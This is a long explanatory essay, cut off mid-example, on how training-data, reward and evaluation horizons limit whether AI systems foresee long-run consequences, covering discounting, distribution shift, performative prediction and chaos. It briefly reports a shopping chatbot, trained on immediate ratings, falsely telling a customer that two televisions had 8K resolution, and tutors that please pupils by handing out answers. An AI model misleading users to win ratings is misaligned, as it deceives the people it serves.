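# Temporal horizons in AI forecasting: whether systems trained on present data can foresee long-run consequences

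## What temporal horizons are and where they are set

A temporal horizon is a limit on how far in time a process takes things into account. Budgets and clinical trials have one, and so do artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers build an AI system from records that stop at some date, adjust it towards results that arrive within some period, and test it for a limited period. People consult such systems on many matters that play out over years, including schooling and health. The question is whether these three limits, when short, leave a system unable to foresee long-run consequences, or able to foresee them but not trained to take them into account.

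Suppose a company builds a chatbot to help fourteen-year-olds with mathematics. It trains the chatbot on last year's tutoring conversations, rewards it according to the ratings pupils give at the end of each session, and tests it for one week. The chatbot gives out answers a little too readily. Pupils like this and their homework improves, but they end up with a weaker grasp of algebra. This becomes apparent only two years later, when the syllabus starts to build on algebra.

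### Training and reward

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly changes those values so that the function's outputs come closer to some target. For a language model, the first target is the next piece of a text. A later stage of training often uses a reward, which is a number attached to an output, and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

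Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its rewards from people's judgements. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the original model until the reward model scores its answers highly. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), developers work this way mainly because people are better at judging good behaviour than at demonstrating it or writing down a reward by hand.

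### Three horizons

The data horizon is the period that the training data cover, together with the date they end. For the tutoring conversations, it is one year, ending last summer. Developers call the end date of a language model's data its knowledge cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a particular source, and finds that the two often differ drastically. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists several dates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4: January 2025 according to the developer, April 2024 according to the model's own output, and both February 2023 and December 2024 by the benchmark's measurement.

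The objective horizon is how far into the future results still affect what training rewards. The tutoring assistant's horizon ends with the session, because the company records nothing after the rating. Many training methods also have a discount factor, a number that shrinks a reward for each step of delay, but changing it cannot account for an exam result that is never included in the reward. Training over longer conversations doesn't help much either. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training extends the horizon across the turns of a conversation, while the consequences for the user mostly begin after the conversation ends. In that study, eight people re-rated chatbot answers after acting on them. Most of the changes in trust were downward, but 71 follow-up ratings are only weak evidence.

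Liang and colleagues measured the gap in a larger experiment on shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on immediate ratings from a language model simulating customers, then had human participants use it. Participants' satisfaction averaged 3.74 out of 5 right after they decided what to buy, but 2.65 once they learned whether the item met their requirements. For a second chatbot, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the averages were 3.69 and 3.71. The outcomes were artificial and arrived within the same study, so the experiment provides evidence about the effect of collecting ratings before or after an outcome, but little about delays of years.

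The evaluation horizon is how long people keep measuring the effects of a system's output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives one week, the same horizon as the tutoring company's, as an example of a long-term evaluation. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of AI tutoring based on 10,000 student submissions, measured whether students took up feedback immediately and left longer-term learning to future work. The controlled trials of chatbot use collected in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ran for three to twelve weeks. Longer evaluations have been proposed. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) sets out measures that range from unit tests to what pupils do after high school, though it includes the last only where researchers can get the data.

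Changing one of these horizons does not change the others. The company could add thirty years of exam records to the training data, and the reward would still stop at the end of the session. If the company followed every pupil for two years and learned exactly what went wrong, the chatbot would still behave the same way until somebody used the findings to retrain it.

### How plausible the tutoring example is

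In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, sets common exams and requires everyone to take the follow-on courses. Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to receive better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in the later courses. The calculus professor who ranked last on later achievement ranked sixth on student ratings and seventh on results in the introductory course. A company that rewarded a chatbot with end-of-session ratings would be relying on much the same signal.

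The evidence on AI tutors is mixed, and much of it covers short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and then took it away for three more (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). Those participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. However, the rule for excluding participants may have kept weaker people in the AI group, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77% in a second experiment that corrected this. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes an experiment in which students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems but then scored 17% worse on a test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice performance by 127% and left test scores level with those of students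 who practised alone.

Other results are more favourable to AI tutoring. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 66.2% of pupils with AI-supported tutoring answered the first question of the next unit correctly, against 60.7% of those with a human tutor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study. Ready answers do seem to harm learning in a way that practice scores don't show, but how much seems to depend on the tutor's design. A test at the end of a session or unit cannot show whether such harm lasts, grows or fades over two years.

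### Failing to predict and failing to weigh

Calling the tutoring assistant "blind" to the pupil's later difficulty could describe two different faults. The assistant may be unable to predict the difficulty, whatever it is asked. Or it may predict the difficulty correctly when asked but not use that forecast when choosing its answers, because training never rewarded anything that depended on it.

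The assistant could predict a consequence without taking it into account when it acts. Research on over-helpful teaching is plentiful, so a language model could probably summarize the dangers of ready answers and still give the next pupil the answer. Liang and colleagues observed something similar with a shopping chatbot whose input always included the true product table. In one case, no television on offer had the 8K resolution that the customer required, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. The case concerns product facts rather than a forecast, but missing information cannot explain the false claim.

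Now suppose the company rebuilds the assistant to choose whichever reply it forecasts will leave the pupil most skilled after two years. This longer objective horizon gives the late consequence full weight, but if the forecasts are poor, the assistant will still give the wrong help.

From outside, the two faults can look identical. The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show this for a decision-maker who is perfectly patient but sees the future through noise. The agent receives a signal about the value of an event t periods away, equal to the true value plus a random error, and combines it with a prior belief about events of that kind. The further off the event, the noisier the signal, and the more the agent sensibly leans on the prior. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to t, the signal receives the weight

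D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the error variance for one period divided by the variance of the prior. Take α = 0.1, a value that Gabaix and Laibson use in an illustration, count in months, and let the prior expectation be zero. At 24 months the weight is 1/3.4, or about 0.29. A real loss of ten points of skill then looks, on average, like a loss of about three. The agent behaves as if it cared little for the future, although it values a later loss exactly as much as an immediate one.

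Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. In their example, a driver hits a large pothole after misjudging its size from a distance, which doesn't show that the driver cared less about the impact because it lay in the future. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. The model describes people, so applying it to AI systems is an analogy, but it suggests a useful check. As-if discounting disappears when the agent has full information, so one can give the tutoring assistant the correct forecast and see whether its replies change. If they do, the fault probably lay in prediction; if they don't, better forecasting is unlikely to help.

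### Two meanings of "present data"

The phrase "trained on present data" can mean that somebody collected the data recently, or that the data describe recent events. A library assembled today contains centuries of records. The tutoring conversations are present data in both senses, while school registers from the 1890s that an archive scanned last month are present data only in the first.

Cheng and colleagues found that new releases of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw training data, contain non-trivial amounts of old material. A language model with a cutoff of last summer may therefore have processed accounts of school reforms and of how they turned out decades later. If the company trains such a model further on one year of conversations, the assistant has a long data horizon for human affairs in general but a very short one for its own effect on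 pupils.

This matters for the claim that AI systems cannot foresee the long run because their data come from the present. On the first meaning, the conclusion does not follow, since recently collected data may cover many slow processes from start to finish. The claim is stronger on the second meaning. But even a long record may lack the relevant case. For example, no archive contains data on pupils who grew up with a chatbot that answered every question immediately.

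### When the world moves away from the data

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. A prediction made today about how well a pupil will handle algebra in two years has a horizon of two years. Over that time, the world may become less like the training data. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and two forms of it matter here.

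In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of an outcome given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. This happens if eleven-year-olds start to use the assistant, which the company trained on fourteen-year-olds, and a given pattern of mistakes still means what it used to mean. The assistant then faces a different mix of familiar cases. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, flawless homework once went with good exam results, but it predicts them much less well after pupils gain access to chatbots that do the homework for them. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example from outside schooling: whether an article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, so the same text can take a different label.

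*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this sort of drift makes predictions worse. Knowledge tracing models predict from a pupil's past answers whether the next one will be correct. The researchers trained several of them on one school year from an online learning platform and tested them on later years, using data from 2019 to 2024. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Every model's score fell as the model aged. The most stable model, an old and simple design with about 2,000 adjustable values, fell by roughly 0.03, while the largest, with over 12 million, fell by roughly 0.17.

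Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to concept shift, but their data don't rule out other causes. The number of pupils on the platform fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to about 51,000 in 2023–24, so the inputs may well have changed too. The two kinds of change also can't always be distinguished. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift has no clear definition where old and new inputs do not overlap. If the old data contained no pupils of a certain kind, there is no earlier relation between inputs and outcomes for those pupils that could have changed.

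### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from several kinds of work. Some of it is formal theory about what a record of a given length can reveal, and some is moral argument about whether distant consequences deserve full weight. Researchers also run experiments that vary the training horizon, test models on periods later than their data, and score forecasts in tournaments, often by the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Others test finished models or follow the users of deployed products. No single study can settle the question, because each one leaves some of the horizons fixed and most observe one system in one setting. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, which found no significant effect of the conditions that it assigned at random. Heavier voluntary use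 was associated with worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used the chatbot, so the heavier use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out of longer trials, and that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently. A two-year trial of the tutoring assistant would face both problems, and the company might well be selling a different model by the time the results came out.

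## What a short record can and cannot reveal about the long run

A record of a short period can fit several long-run outcomes that differ enormously. Take two quantities that both start at 1. One grows exponentially, at 10% per unit of time with continuous compounding, so its value at time t is e^(0.1t). The other follows a logistic curve, which describes growth that slows as it nears a ceiling, such as an epidemic running out of people to infect. With a ceiling of 1,000, its rate of change is

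dy/dt = 0.1 · y · (1 − y/1000).

While y is small, the bracket is very close to 1 and the growth is nearly exponential.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 1.006 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 1.05 |
| 60 | 403 | 288 | 1.40 |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 957 | 23 |

The ratio in the last column equals 1 + (e^(0.1t) − 1)/1000. The ceiling affects only the second term, which is at most 0.0064 up to time 20. Someone who measures the quantity with a 5% error cannot detect a 0.6% difference.

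Averaging n independent measurements from the same window shrinks the error only by a factor of the square root of n, and it does not reduce errors that the measurements share, such as a slow drift in the instrument. The observer also has to estimate the starting value and the growth rate from the same data, and small changes to these can hide most of the gap. An exponential that starts at 1.0008 and grows at 9.968% stays within 0.08% of the logistic curve up to time 20. With independent errors of 5%, it would take roughly 50,000 measurements spread over the window for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, the data would be consistent with any ceiling from about 500 upwards, or with no ceiling. If the observer waits until time 40, about 300 measurements are enough to detect the difference.

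### When even perfect early data are not enough

The slower curve discussed so far is exactly logistic. If an observer knows this and can measure without error, three values determine the whole curve, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. But early data rarely show that a process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows down. Below that halfway point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not distinguish them. Statisticians call the ceiling unidentifiable from such data.

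Different long-run outcomes can fit the same short record, even when no one has built this into the equation. In a simulated epidemic with two groups of people, Sandberg and colleagues found two different combinations of immunity and incubation time that produced the same case numbers for 18 days. After that, the curves diverged sharply. Laboratory work has a similar problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) examined growth models for spheroids, small balls of cells, using 22 observations from the first five days. The observations showed that the maximum size was larger than any size yet observed, but they did not set an upper limit on it.

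A current dispute about AI progress has the same form. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that each new model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and forecast a near-term plateau, whereas METR's exponential curve keeps rising. The S-shaped model fitted better than the alternatives tested within the same framework, but a good fit to past data is weak evidence about a ceiling. By the paper's own account, the forecast depends on whether there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The existing data cannot show whether there will be one. METR's measurements kept rising after the paper appeared, and according to *On the estimation and validity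 of AI time horizons* (2026) the chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

### When a short record is enough

Some short records settle long-run questions. This is easiest when the mechanism stays fixed while its inputs change, because anyone who knows the rule that turns today's state into tomorrow's can apply it repeatedly. *The Scale Problem in AI*, an essay about systems that learn from episodes of limited length, gives the example of a long train journey. The journey consists of many short events of a familiar kind, so a model that has learned those events can probably predict the whole trip.

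Knowing part of the mechanism can help too. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy measurements taken before its midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it. Knowing the rate removed some of the bias but did not narrow the spread of the estimates, so no single forecast became very dependable.

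A fixed mechanism is not enough for a short record to reveal the long run. The logistic equation never changes, yet the part of it that matters later is hidden in the early record. The record also has to cover the relevant range of conditions, and any step that a forecaster extrapolates repeatedly has to be accurate enough to keep errors from piling up. Slow influences are a particular problem because, as *The Scale Problem in AI* notes, an effect may be negligible over a short episode and important over a long one. Climate emulators, which are machine-learning models that imitate physical climate models, are a test of how far a fixed mechanism helps when conditions leave the range of the training data.

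Another way to work around a short record is to observe cases of different ages at once, as a census does. Suppose that in a single school year 90% of first-year pupils, 80% of second-years and 50% of third-years choose to continue with mathematics. Multiplying the three rates suggests, without following any pupil for three years, that about 36% of an entering class should still be studying it after that time.

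The calculation assumes that today's first-years will behave in their third year as today's third-years do. It fails if the younger pupils have grown up with a tutoring chatbot and the older ones have not. The calculation also depends on knowing the pupils' ages. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) shows, for a model of fluctuating microbial populations, that the growth rate can be learned only from the order of the observations in time. Undated population counts would show which sizes are common but not how fast the population moves between them. A census avoids this problem because each person's age records elapsed time. But nobody can have used a new product for longer than it has been available, so a census taken in the chatbot's second year cannot include a pupil who has used it for five years.

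The remaining option is to read about earlier long processes, such as past school reforms. *The Scale Problem in AI* says the language model GPT-3 is fairly good at questions about long timescales because its training text consists of people's descriptions, which compress events and pick out what mattered. This approach fails when nothing comparable has happened before, or when writers recorded the striking cases and left out the ordinary ones. Even a full archive may contain few independent examples, since fifty years of records cover only five separate decades. Researchers can test how much written history helps by taking vintage language models, whose training text stops at a chosen past date, and comparing their forecasts with what happened next.

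### Christiano's reply to Barak and Edelman

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, began an exchange in which participants disagreed about how much AI systems can learn about long processes from short examples. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they doubt that this superiority extends to strategy over years. They expect a firm made up entirely of AI to have little advantage over a rival with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

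Barak and Edelman's main argument is that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon lengthens. An elaborate weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks for later dates, until both do about as well as the long-run average. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in company strategy and politics, because both involve many people who are hard to predict. If so, a more intelligent planner has the greatest advantage at medium horizons.

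Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train a system on long tasks. Suppose a system receives its reward only after a fixed number of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 60% of attempts would avoid a dead end for ten actions, but only 0.6% would for a hundred, so the system would seldom receive any useful signal about what works on long tasks. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks that can be graded on their own, such as predicting the next piece of a text or writing a program that passes a test.

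The essay also cites Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later ran large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, considered this the weakest part of the essay. He argued that companies don't select their leaders perfectly, that leaders also rely on experience and on abilities the tests miss, and that the high pay of chief executives suggests their abilities do affect results. He seems right about the limits of the Swedish data, which compare occupations and don't show how much extra ability would improve a given leader's plans.

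Christiano also disputed the claim that training on short examples leads to poor long-range understanding. He agreed that AI systems will be worse at complex skills if performance can be judged only over a long period. But a system trained on many short examples can learn a lot about how the world works over longer periods. By learning to predict the next piece of text, language models have already gained a reasonable grasp of slow processes and of the later effects that actions tend to have. He concluded that developers could probably adapt such a system quickly to pursue long-term goals. In his view, most long-range planning consists of short stretches of reasoning about long-term matters. He left open how far activities such as forming new concepts depend on longer experience.

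His argument is convincing for processes that people have already watched and described. The next word in a history book often depends on what happened decades after the events on the previous page, so a short training task can use data with a long horizon. The argument is less convincing where no such description exists. *The Scale Problem in AI* argues that collecting data about processes of length L takes time proportional to L. Adding users does not shorten that time. A million fifteen-minute tutoring sessions add up to more than 28 years of tutoring, but none of them shows what happens to a pupil a year later.

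In the comments on *The Scale Problem in AI*, one reader objected that knowledge of slow processes helps even in predicting short episodes. To predict what people entering an office will do in the next few minutes, for example, a system may need to understand jobs and families. When the essay's author asked how the system would learn why the people were there, the reader suggested that it could read human stories and other media. Reading them again relies on someone else having watched the long process. The time needed to collect data is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for consequences without a close precedent, which include many consequences of AI itself.

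Christiano's argument and the essay's are largely compatible. A language model may understand slow processes about as well as the people whose writing it learned from and still gain little from being cleverer than they are.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Past data can lack a precedent for what happens when people act on a model's output. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Data from before the bank introduced its model do not show this effect, however many years they cover.

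Let θ stand for a model's adjustable values and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected error of all the available models on data drawn from D(θ*). Retraining it on the data it helped produce would return the same model.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be restated with a school. Suppose a company sells a program that predicts which pupils will pass an algebra exam. Before the school uses it, 70% of pupils with strong early work pass, and 30% of those with weak early work do. The school then uses the predictions to assign pupils to advanced or basic classes. Suppose this raises the first group's pass rate above 70%, and lowers the second's below 30%, by a quarter of the distance between each group's predicted rate and 50%. The company retrains the program after every exam.

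| Version of the program | Predicted pass rate, strong early work | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before use | 70% | 75% |
| Retrained once | 75% | 76.25% |
| Retrained twice | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| Stable point | 76.67% | 76.67% |

Each retraining cuts the distance to the stable point by three quarters. For pupils with weak early work, the figures mirror these and end at 23.33%. The final program is perfectly calibrated, so an accuracy check on the latest data would show no problem, even though the weaker pupils now do worse than they did before the school used it.

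The stable program, with an average Brier score of 0.179, also does not have the smallest error. A program that predicted 90% for the stronger group and 10% for the weaker one would score 0.170, although the true rates would then be 80% and 20%. Its forecasts would be further from the true rates, but they would push the outcomes further apart and so make them easier to predict. Including a forecast's consequences in its score therefore does not ensure that those consequences are good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly warns that some methods for reaching stability may favour models under which the data vary less, which can increase bias.

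Retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is sufficiently well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. They also give a case where the data change too much, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. A traffic service would have a similar problem if drivers avoided a road after every warning of a jam and filled it after every all-clear.

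Language models can affect their own future training data too, because some of the text they generate ends up on the web. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites findings that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate, but the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated text is small enough.

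Retraining is slow when consequences take years to appear, because the company must wait for the outcomes. If the algebra exam comes two years after the prediction, the company needs four years to train the third version in the table. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, no matter when people use it. A program whose effect on schools builds up over the years would break that assumption, and the point that retraining moves towards would keep shifting.

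### Errors that no data remove

In some systems, forecasts fail at long range even when the forecaster knows the mechanism perfectly. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the starting number doubles at each step. If the forecaster knows the start to within a millionth, the error can reach about one half after 19 steps, and the forecast is then worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely, to within a billionth, extends this by only ten steps, to 29.

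Systems that amplify small differences in this way are called chaotic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same behaviour in a simple model of the atmosphere. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) uses his work to introduce a related problem with epidemics, which aren't strictly chaotic but also magnify small uncertainties as they grow. Castro and colleagues fitted a model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past data well, but the plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the parameter combinations that fitted the data led to a peak under the existing restrictions. The actual peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the restrictions.

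Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data generated by their own model and still found a wide range of possible trajectories, so faulty data were not the whole explanation. Adding data points did not always narrow the range. Waiting did resolve whether the epidemic would peak, so this limit is milder than chaos, where each new observation only moves the same short forecasting window forward.

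Chaos prevents some long-run forecasts but not others. Under the doubling rule, nobody can say where the number will be after a thousand steps, but for almost every starting number the long-run average is one half. Similarly, a forecaster can give a town's usual July temperature without knowing the weather on a particular day next July. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on whether a planner has to predict a particular outcome or an average. They say in a footnote that they don't mean chaos in its full formal sense, and they don't measure how fast small differences grow in companies or governments. If those differences grow quickly, human planners face the same limit, and an AI system that forecasts no better than a simple average may still do as well as anyone.

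## How training objectives set how far ahead a system looks

How much weight late consequences get depends on the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the general name for training with rewards, the objective is the formula that combines the rewards into the single number that training increases. The most popular objective, according to Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, is the discounted return:

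G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … = Σ γ^t · r(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose a system with discount factor γ earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, so the endless stream of rewards is worth as much as 100 undiscounted ones. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they count less. The first 100 steps account for 63% of the total weight, the next 100 for 23%, and all later steps for the remaining 13%.

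| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Present value of 2 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.98 |

The last column shows how γ can change a decision. If a system can get a reward of 1 now or 2 after 100 steps, it should wait only if 2γ^100 is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.993. A system trained with γ = 0.99 takes the 1, while one trained with γ = 0.999 waits.

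The formula gives the horizon in steps, so its length in calendar time depends on what counts as a step. If the tutoring assistant from the earlier example takes one step per session and a pupil has two sessions a week, an effective horizon of 100 steps is about a year. If each reply is a step and a session has twenty replies, the same γ gives a horizon of five sessions, or two and a half weeks.

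When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes an app that decides whether to send its users push notifications. With this setting, the app's best policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, is always to send, although constant notifications may annoy users and hurt the app later.

### Why engineers discount

Dewanto and Gallagher mention two kinds of task that call for discounting future rewards: those involving money, which loses value through inflation, and those that may end by chance. Suppose a process continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. A reward t steps ahead then arrives with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

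This works only if the system's actions do not affect the chance of stopping. In an example from *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), they do, because a recommender loses a user for good after one failed recommendation. It serves two equally common types of user, A and B. Niche content succeeds 95% of the time with type A but only 10% with type B, while mainstream content succeeds 79% of the time with type A and 81% with type B. Mainstream content is better for the next recommendation, succeeding 80% of the time on average against 52.5% for niche content. But in the long run it leads to about 4.0 successes per user, compared with about 9.6 for niche content. The paper also proves that making the best next choice can fall short of the long-run optimum by any factor. The far-sighted policy in this example isn't better for everyone, since it drives away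 90% of type B users immediately.

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) note in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* that discounting is nearly universal in reinforcement learning with neural networks, even when the real goal is to maximize undiscounted total reward. One reason is that in an endless task, this total can be infinite under many different policies, so it can't be used to compare them.

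Another reason to discount future rewards is to reduce noise. If every reward carries independent random noise of the same size, the variance of an undiscounted total over 2,000 steps is 2,000 times that of a single reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it is about 50 times as large. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in simulated robot tasks, where training without a discount was also less stable.

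Discounting also helps algorithms reach an answer. Many estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, then repeatedly correct each estimate using the estimates for the situations that come next. With exact calculations, each full round of corrections multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Halving the error takes at most 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, but can take about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

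A low γ may therefore not reflect what a system's developers considered important. They may have wanted good results over 2,000 steps and chosen 0.99 because training failed otherwise. The system still learns from an objective that gives almost no weight to rewards in the second thousand steps.

### Fixed horizons and average reward

An engineer can instead add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, H, weighting them equally and ignoring any later rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this can mean either that the task ends after H steps or that the system looks H steps ahead each time it acts.

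A system that plans ten steps ahead can behave very differently depending on whether its task ends after ten steps or continues. Suppose the system can earn a reward of 1 point per step by staying where it is, or a single reward of 3 points by leaving, after which it earns nothing. If the task ends after ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and leave on the tenth. If the task continues and the system makes a new ten-step plan at every step, each plan also ends with leaving, but the system never leaves because each new plan postpones the departure by another step.

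Average reward removes the need to choose a horizon. It is the mean reward per step over an unlimited future:

g = lim (1/T) · E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1)] as T grows without limit,

where E stands for the expected value. A lasting improvement counts in full however late it begins. However, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the average does not depend on anything that happens within a finite time. A policy that earns 1 from the start has the same average as one that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 from then on. If the million steps are a pupil's entire schooling, this is a poor way to compare them.

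The average reward can also jump when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step but has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of entering a state that yields no further reward. Its average is 0 because it eventually enters that state, while a policy with no such risk has an average of 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make it inefficient to train a system by small adjustments.

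### Blackwell optimality

The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it gives the highest discounted return for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. It distinguishes between the two policies with equal averages, because the one that earns rewards from the start has the higher return at every γ.

Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many situations and actions and the rules of the task stay fixed. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. For any policy and starting point, the discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so the returns are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies and starting points to compare, one of these values is the closest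 to 1. Between that value and 1, the ranking of policies doesn't change, so a policy that is best at one γ in that range is best throughout it.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates a related result, that the range of the discount factor γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. In a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps, there are two intervals, and the best policy switches from taking the 1 to waiting for the 2 when γ is about 0.993. If the 2 arrived after 10,000 steps, the switch would come at about 0.99993.

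No single value of the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 for every task. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a value that is guaranteed to be high enough for a given finite task, but calculating it requires the task's exact probabilities and rewards, which nobody has for a classroom or a company. Even with them, a γ that close to 1 may bring back the noise and slow convergence that discounting was meant to avoid.

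### Hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists often describe people's choices with a different curve. In hyperbolic discounting, an amount A after a delay D has the present value

V = A/(1 + kD),

where k sets how steeply value falls. This has the same form as the weight that Gabaix and Laibson derived for a patient decision-maker with noisy forecasts.

With k = 0.1 per day, 100 in 30 days has a present value of 100/4, or 25, so 50 today is preferred. If both are postponed by 60 days, the 50 is worth 50/7, or about 7.1, and the 100 is worth 100/10, or 10, so the 100 is preferred. The preference switches when the 50 is 20 days away. Someone who plans to wait for the 100 will therefore change their mind as the date of the 50 approaches, even without learning anything new.

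This preference reversal cannot happen with a constant γ. Postponing both options by d days multiplies both values by γ^d, which leaves their order unchanged. The constant factor is also convenient for algorithms, because the return from today equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow. Dewanto and Gallagher leave hyperbolic discounting out of their comparison because it lacks the constant factor's useful mathematical properties. A language model could still learn the human pattern from its training text, even if its training uses no hyperbolic formula.

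### How greedy choices can add up to long plans

A recommender is greedy if it picks whichever item has the highest score now, without planning later picks. Carroll and colleagues show that a greedy system can still approach the best long-run policy if the score predicts a long-term result and developers keep retraining the predictor. They give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose one recommendation at a time but scored each by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session.

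For example, a program might teach a three-lesson course. At each lesson, it either continues with theory or switches to drill, which ends the teaching. The company measures how many problems the pupil solves by the end of term. The pupil solves 4 problems if the program switches at lesson 1, 3 if it switches at lesson 2, and 2 if it switches at lesson 3. A pupil who gets three lessons of theory solves 10.

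The original program chooses drill, except for rare random choices that let the company observe the alternative. The company trains a predictor on the resulting data, and the next version of the program picks the option with the higher predicted total. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the predicted total for drill, then theory.

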